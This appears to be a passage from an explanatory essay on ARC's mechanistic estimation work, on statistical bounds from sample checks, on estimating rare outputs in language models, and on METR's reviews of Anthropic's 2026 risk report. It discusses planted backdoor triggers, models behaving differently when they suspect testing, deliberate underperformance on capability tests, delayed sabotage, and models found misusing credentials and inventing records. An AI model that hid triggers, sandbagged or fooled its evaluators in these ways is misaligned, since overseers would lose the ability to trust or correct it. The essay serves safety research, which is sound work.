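ARC demonstrates the method on a logic circuit with eight inputs. The circuit has two halves that use the same inputs, and a final OR gate combines their outputs. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 input combinations. If an explanation assigns probability p to TRUE for each combination, the remaining surprise is 256 × log₂(1/p).

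With no explanation, p is one half, and the total surprise is 256 bits. The first clue is that the final gate is OR, not AND, which takes one bit to state. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three quarters of the time, so the total drops to about 107 bits.

The next clue is the pattern of NOT gates. The two halves have the same layout, which gives 15 pairs of matching connections. Stating whether the two connections in a pair have the same arrangement of NOT gates takes one bit per pair. The pattern makes the two halves slightly more likely to disagree, which raises p to 0.78. The last clue is that wherever one half has an AND gate, the other has an OR gate. Stating this for seven pairs of gates takes seven bits.

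| What the explanation includes | Cost of the explanation | p | Remaining surprise | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0 | 0.50 | 256 | 256 |
| The final OR gate | 1 | 0.75 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The OR gate and the NOT gates | 16 | 0.78 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| All the gates | 23 | 1 | 0 | 23 |

Together, the clues show that one half always outputs the opposite of the other. The two-input circuit (a AND b) OR (NOT a OR NOT b) works the same way, so its output is always true. In this example the best explanation is also a proof, though ARC doesn't expect that in general.

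The third row reduces the total by less than a tenth of a bit, but the complete explanation builds on it. An automated search that kept only clear improvements could therefore stop too early. Surprise accounting only compares explanations that somebody has already found.

### The certainty given up

A heuristic explanation can be badly wrong with no sign of it. Someone who has noticed only the final OR gate would estimate that the circuit outputs TRUE 75% of the time, when it actually does so 100% of the time. A heuristic explanation could also underestimate the risk of failure, by treating two safeguards as independent when they fail on the same inputs.

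A good estimate also doesn't rule out exceptions. For the network y OR F(x) from the hardness proof, a heuristic explanation might give a correct estimate that F is true on about one assignment in a trillion, but that estimate wouldn't settle whether F is ever true. ARC's method avoids the coNP-hard question by estimating averages instead, which is easier.

Backdoors are particularly difficult because an attacker can deliberately create the kind of hidden connection that the method assumes is absent. ARC hopes to deal with this by building the explanation during training, so that it accounts for how training shaped the network. This would not help someone who receives a finished network from a developer they do not trust.

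### Estimates that compete with sampling

In 2025, ARC adopted a more concrete goal, which ARC's *Competing with sampling* calls the matching sampling principle. Given a network's weights and a suitable explanation, an algorithm should estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling does in the same time. The explanation can be about as long as the list of weights. ARC no longer requires proof or an explanation that a person can understand.

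The algorithm must also be mechanistic, roughly meaning that it derives its estimate from the network's structure. Suppose the explanation suggests an average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs the algorithm tries. Random sampling would estimate the average as 1, whereas a mechanistic algorithm uses 1 for those 100 inputs and 0 for all the others, because nothing in the explanation connects the 100 inputs to the rest.

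Such an algorithm can use a network's structure to be more accurate than sampling. Suppose a network has 100 input bits but only the first ten affect its output. If the explanation includes this fact, the algorithm can run the network on all 1,024 combinations of those ten bits and get the exact average output. Sampling 1,024 random inputs would typically give an error of about 1.6 percentage points if the network outputs 1 half the time.

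An explanation could simply contain the answer. To prevent this, ARC gives the network a second input and requires accurate averages for randomly chosen values of it. The explanation is too short to list an answer for every value.

By the end of 2025, ARC had algorithms that match sampling on several problems with random components, such as estimating how often a random logical formula is true. It had also made partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, in which only the second layer of weights is trained.

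ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports the main result of 2026, on multilayer perceptrons with random weights. Its algorithm starts with a statistical description of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes that description, without ever running the network. For example, if a ReLU neuron's total input follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.4. The algorithm also tracks how the neurons vary together and how far their activations depart from a bell curve.

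For a fixed number of layers, ARC proved that the algorithm beats sampling once the layers are wide enough. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the best versions beat sampling across seven orders of magnitude of computation. In some cases they needed less than a hundredth as many operations for the same error. They often took longer to run, because ARC had not optimized the code for the hardware.

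The method gets worse as networks get deeper. In 2026, ARC launched a public contest to improve it, initially on networks with eight hidden layers. jamesrahenry, a contestant, describes a version of the contest that uses networks with 32 layers and offers more than $150,000 in prizes.

Trained networks are the bigger obstacle. In a random network, the algorithm can ignore most of the complicated ways in which neurons vary together, but training can make some of them important. ARC hopes to identify which ones to track by updating the explanation at each training step. In his talk *Low probability estimation* (2025), Jacob Hilton reported that methods using only a model's outputs still did better than ARC's at estimating the probability of rare outputs in small trained language models.

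*Returning to ARC*, by the organization's executive director, describes the programme as two bets. The first is that every regularity in a calculation has a good explanation, which the director considers very likely. The second is that finding an explanation for a trained network is not much harder than training it, which the director gives less than even odds. The director gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete, and thinks a failure could well become apparent within six to twelve months.

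## What a sample check can support in a safety argument

ARC compares its algorithms with random sampling because sampling is hard to outperform. Sampling needs no explanation of the network, works on a model of any size, and has a guarantee that takes only a few lines to derive.

### What a clean test establishes

Suppose a researcher draws N inputs independently from some distribution and checks each one. A failure might be an input on which a circuit disagrees with the network, or one on which a chatbot does something dangerous. If the true failure rate is p, each input passes with probability 1 − p, so

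probability of N passes in a row = (1 − p)ᴺ ≤ exp(−pN)

If p is 3/N or more, this probability is at most exp(−3), which is just under 5%. A researcher who sees no failures can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that

p < 3/N

After 10,000 clean runs, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a service that answers a billion requests a day would fail 300,000 times a day. Lowering the bound to one in a billion takes 3 billion clean runs, or about 95 years of computing at one second per run.

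Raising the confidence level takes far fewer extra runs than lowering the bound on the failure rate. If none of N sampled runs fails, the bound is about 3/N at 95% confidence and 6.9/N at 99.9%, so getting the same bound at the higher confidence takes about 2.3 times as many runs. A single failure in the sample raises the 95% bound to about 4.7/N.

The 95% means that a system that fails more often than the bound allows has less than a 5% chance of producing a clean run. The probability that a system with a clean run is safe can differ from 95%, because it also depends on how likely the system was to be safe beforehand.

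The bound applies only if the runs are independent and the inputs are new, so it doesn't apply when a researcher uses the same prompts to find a circuit and to test it. It also depends on what counts as one draw. The original tests of the indirect object circuit used thousands of prompts but only 15 sentence templates. Those templates weren't a random draw from all the sentence forms people use. Even if they had been, a circuit that passed on all 15 could still fail on up to 18% of forms.

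### Bounds for averages

Many checks produce an average score instead of a count of failures. For a score that always lies between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average over N independent runs is likely to be from the true average:

probability of an error of t or more ≤ 2 · exp(−2Nt²)

Setting the right-hand side to 5% gives t ≈ 1.36/√N. With 10,000 runs, the measured average is therefore within about 1.4 percentage points of the true average with at least 95% probability. Making the estimate ten times as precise takes 100 times as many runs.

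The most detailed hypothesis about the parenthesis checker had an accuracy of 82% over 2,000 scrubbed runs. If those runs were independent, the true accuracy for that pool of strings is within about three points of 82%. The same calculation gives no such range for the log loss, because log loss has no upper limit and a few very confident mistakes could change the average a lot. A precise average also doesn't show that the hypothesis is right, since errors in opposite directions can cancel out.

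Sampling can give a tighter accuracy bound than a proof. Gross and colleagues proved a lower bound averaging 95.3% for their small transformers, whose true accuracy averages 99.92%. Testing one of these networks on 10,000 random sequences would typically put its accuracy above about 98.5%, with 95% confidence. But the team can recalculate the proved bound for a different input distribution, while the sampling bound applies only to the distribution the sample came from.

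### When deployment differs from the test

Suppose deployment makes some inputs more common than they were in the test, but none more than r times as common. The failing inputs as a group then can't become more than r times as common either, so after N clean runs the bound is

failure rate in deployment < 3r/N

If r is 100, then 10,000 clean runs allow a failure rate of up to 3%, and bringing the bound back to 3 in 10,000 takes a million clean runs.

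For text, r can be very large even when the change looks mild. Suppose the test draws each of a prompt's 20 tokens separately, and deployment makes some tokens 1.5 times as likely at every position. A prompt made entirely of those tokens becomes 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300, times as likely. After 10,000 runs without a failure, the bound is close to 100%, which is useless. This figure assumes the worst case, in which the failures are concentrated in exactly the prompts that became more common. Often they won't be, but the test doesn't rule that out.

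A sample check gives no bound on failures for inputs that the test distribution leaves out. If 1% of the prompts in deployment are in a language missing from the test, the researcher has to allow for failure on all of them, in addition to the failures allowed by the bound for the other 99%.

One remedy is to test on real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes having a new model continue past conversations, with identifying details removed. According to figures from June 2026, the method used about 1.3 million conversations and could measure behaviours as rare as about one in 200,000 messages. Recent models also often suspect that they are being tested, so they may behave differently on test inputs than in deployment. OpenAI found that some models followed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests.

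### Inputs that someone chooses

A low average failure rate offers little protection against someone trying to cause a failure. At a rate of 3 in 10,000, an attacker who sends random prompts needs about 3,300 attempts on average, and a short program can send that many. An attacker who learns from each attempt will usually need fewer. Once the attacker finds a prompt that works, the failure rate on that prompt is 100%, however rare failures were in the test.

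Safety against an attacker depends on whether the attacker can reach any failing input. That question covers the whole domain, so answering it means solving the coNP-hard problem that sampling was supposed to avoid.

Hidden triggers are even harder to find. A random sample will almost certainly miss a trigger that is one long, specific string of tokens, and a cleverer search may not do much better. Cryptographers have shown that, under standard assumptions, someone who trains a network can plant a trigger that no efficient method can find.

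Developers also search for failures deliberately. OpenAI gives AI agents a large amount of compute to look for ways to make a model misbehave, and lets them adjust the task after each attempt. These agents have caught models using other people's credentials and inventing replacement records without telling the user. This kind of search is much better than random sampling at finding counterexamples. But if it finds nothing, the 3/N bound doesn't apply, because the agents chose the inputs instead of drawing them from a stated distribution.

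### Whether knowing the mechanism helps

All of these bounds treat the network as a black box. Supporters of interpretability hope that knowing how a network works will let them predict its behaviour on untested inputs. One of the inventors of causal scrubbing argued for explaining a model's good score on a test set because someone who knows why the model does well might be able to tell whether it will also do well on a particular new distribution.

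Two networks could both correctly add any two whole numbers below 100, one by memorizing all 10,000 sums and the other by adding digit by digit and carrying. Testing their outputs on all 10,000 pairs couldn't distinguish them. A researcher who knew the mechanisms would expect the first network to fail on 346 + 518 and would have some reason to hope that the second would get it right.

The group that tested causal scrubbing on hand-built graphs in 2023 was more pessimistic. They pointed out that two implementations can behave identically on a test set and very differently elsewhere. An interpretation should therefore reassure people no more than the most malicious implementation that fits it. The second network might carry digits correctly except when the first number is 7,381. If no test used 7,381 as the first number, every patching experiment could have confirmed that the network carries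 digits correctly, and the explanation would still be wrong for the inputs that mattered.

Some evidence supports the optimistic view. The explanation of the indirect object circuit correctly predicted a weakness on prompts outside the original templates, which testing outputs on those templates would not have suggested. But it predicted the direction of the change in the model's behavior better than the size.

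The pessimistic argument is logically sound, but taken literally it counts against every finite test, because a malicious implementation can also pass any number of output tests. Anyone who dismisses mechanistic evidence for this reason would have to dismiss ordinary testing too. The useful question is therefore how likely a malicious implementation is and whether the evidence makes it less likely.

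Suppose there is a 1% chance that a network contains a trigger too rare for any test to hit. The network would pass the tests with or without the trigger, so a million passes don't lower that chance. They may raise it slightly, because they rule out some other possible faults. Mechanistic evidence can lower the chance only if the trigger would have left some trace in what the researcher examined.

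A researcher can sometimes avoid checking every input by editing the network. In the network y OR F(x), the neurons that compute F are visible in the weights even if no test makes F true. A researcher who proposes that the network copies y can see that these neurons also feed the output, and can delete them. The remaining network does copy y, so nobody has to find out whether F is ever true.

That is an advantage over testing outputs, but it is difficult to use on a language model. Even the best-studied circuits explain only a small part of what a model does, so deleting everything unexplained would remove most of what makes the model useful. A trigger could also share neurons with useful computation, leaving no separate part to delete.

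The argument for trusting sample checks is more convincing than the argument against when the concern is an ordinary failure, such as memorization, because nothing has selected for a mechanism that looks right in tests. The argument against is more convincing when an attacker, or training itself, may have selected for a network whose exceptions don't show up in tests.

### Estimating the probability of rare outputs

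Some researchers have tried to measure failure rates that are too low for ordinary sampling. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied three small models, with one, two and four layers, on eight kinds of randomly generated prompt, including strings of English words and fragments of Python code. The rare event was the model ranking a particular token as the most likely to come next.

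"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" first ran about 4.3 billion prompts for each model and prompt type to measure how often the model output each token. It then tested estimation methods on 256 tokens with rates between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, giving each method only 65,536 runs. At a rate of 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁹, ordinary sampling with that budget would almost always find no examples, so it could not tell the two rates apart.

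One approach, importance sampling, samples a rare event more often than it occurs and then corrects for the oversampling. Suppose a model fails whenever its prompt begins with "zebra", which happens once in a million prompts. The researcher instead draws prompts so that half begin with "zebra". Each failure counts as one millionth divided by one half, or two millionths. Half the prompts fail, so the average is one millionth, which is the true failure rate.

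It is hard to know to try "zebra". Wu and Hilton used gradients to estimate which tokens would push the model towards the target output. One version of their method adjusted the probability of each token separately and worked better on the smaller models. The other changed a prompt one token at a time, so it could detect effects that depend on combinations of tokens, and worked better on the larger models.

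Their second approach, activation extrapolation, extrapolates from the model's activations instead of searching for failing prompts. The main version records the activations just before the output on ordinary prompts and splits each set into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines the first part from one prompt with the second part from another. With 65,536 prompts, this gives about 4.3 billion artificial combinations, and the estimate is the share of them that would produce the target token. The method assumes that the two parts are independent, an assumption similar to those in ARC's heuristic explanations.

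To compare the methods, they scored an estimate q of a true probability p by

loss = p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

The loss is zero for a perfect estimate, about 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low, and about 1.4 for one ten times too high. The larger penalty for underestimates suits safety work, where missing a danger is usually worse than a false alarm. Importance sampling did best, followed by activation extrapolation, and both beat ordinary sampling.

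Wu and Hilton still thought activation extrapolation was worth pursuing, because importance sampling doesn't work when nobody can find an input that makes the model fail. Their example is a model that outputs a 256-bit code, the SHA-256 hash of its input. Finding an input that produces a particular hash is computationally infeasible, but it's easy to estimate that a random input has about a 1 in 2²⁵⁶ chance of producing it.

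That estimate would not protect against a planted trigger. Suppose a model misbehaves whenever the hash of its prompt equals a stored value, and an attacker chose that value by hashing a secret phrase. A random prompt has a tiny probability of causing the misbehaviour, and the estimate of that probability may be accurate, but the attacker can type the phrase at any time.

A low estimated failure rate is more useful against a model that behaves well in training and badly once it finds signs that it is in deployment. Wu and Hilton suggest building a distribution broad enough to give some probability to every input the model could meet in deployment. This keeps r, the largest ratio of an input's probability in deployment to its probability under the broad distribution, finite, but r may be huge. If r is a trillion, guaranteeing a failure rate below one in a thousand in deployment requires a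 rate below 10⁻¹⁵ on the broad distribution. Showing that by sampling would take 3 × 10¹⁵ runs without a failure, so the idea depends on much better estimation methods.

Their own experiments were very different from this. The tokens in each prompt were independent of one another, and the behaviour was a single output token, which a developer could block. The failures that worry developers usually involve long outputs or a series of actions.

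*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) revisits the problem with a new family of scoring rules and a different estimator. It reports that importance sampling often finds no triggering input for the rarest targets and so estimates their probability as zero. Activation extrapolation tends instead to overestimate the probability of rare events, because uncorrelated activations can still depend on one another.

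The new estimator splits a rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, a one-in-a-billion event could be split into nine stages, with one in ten of the remaining inputs passing each stage. Estimating nine probabilities of about one in ten takes far fewer runs than waiting for a one-in-a-billion event. But the method needs a score that rises as inputs get closer to failure. A password-like trigger may not provide such a score, since an almost correct password can have the same effect as a completely wrong one.

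### Anthropic's risk report and METR's review

Developers already have to make safety arguments without checking an explanation on every input. In August 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a *Risk Report* covering several kinds of catastrophic risk. One is misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low.

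The argument has eight main claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to be concealing strong abilities. The third is that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Anthropic supports this claim with its experience of earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, an analysis of how it trained the current models, and an alignment assessment. Other claims concern misalignment that appears only in some contexts, and how likely the company's safeguards are to prevent serious harm.

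None of the eight is a claim that researchers know the mechanism behind the models' behaviour, let alone that they have checked one on every input. Interpretability could therefore only be supporting evidence for one of them, most naturally through the alignment assessment. Anthropic lists as a limitation that some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects, which is the same rare-trigger problem.

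In October, METR, an organization that evaluates the capabilities and risks of AI systems, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because the safeguards or the alignment training had worked. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Partly because of examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

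Their doubt about detection matters because a passed test is informative only if a dangerous model would probably have failed it. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being misaligned, and an aligned model passes the assessment 99% of the time. A pass lowers the chance of misalignment only to about 9% if a misaligned model would pass 90% of the time, but to about 0.6% if it would pass 5% of the time. Adding more tests that a misaligned model would usually pass may not help much, because a model that can fool one of them can probably fool the others.

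The argument from limited capabilities partly avoids this problem. If a model couldn't cause a catastrophe even if it tried, it doesn't matter which inputs would make it try. But researchers also measure capabilities with sample checks, and a model might deliberately do badly on them, which is why Anthropic's first claim is about concealed abilities. The argument also gets weaker as models become more capable.

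Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, though METR says that Anthropic made no redactions and that the conclusions did not change.

METR had reached a similar verdict in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's earlier claim that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research and development (METR, 2026). It agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate, partly because a staff survey had a small sample and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because of its own evaluations and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

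METR's (2026) separate review of sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 relied partly on weeks of public use without a major incident. This is also a sample check, and in some ways a good one, because the inputs come from deployment itself. But users' requests are not independent draws, failures count only if someone notices them, and weeks of use would not reveal a model that begins sabotage only after some future event.

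Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, thinks that outside evaluators can't yet verify much. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that companies' safety claims are too general to confirm or disprove, and that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on alignment tests. A rating of "low" lacks the definition of failure and the stated distribution of inputs that even the 3/N bound requires. Cotra wants companies and evaluators to publish much more of the underlying evidence so that outside scientists can judge it.
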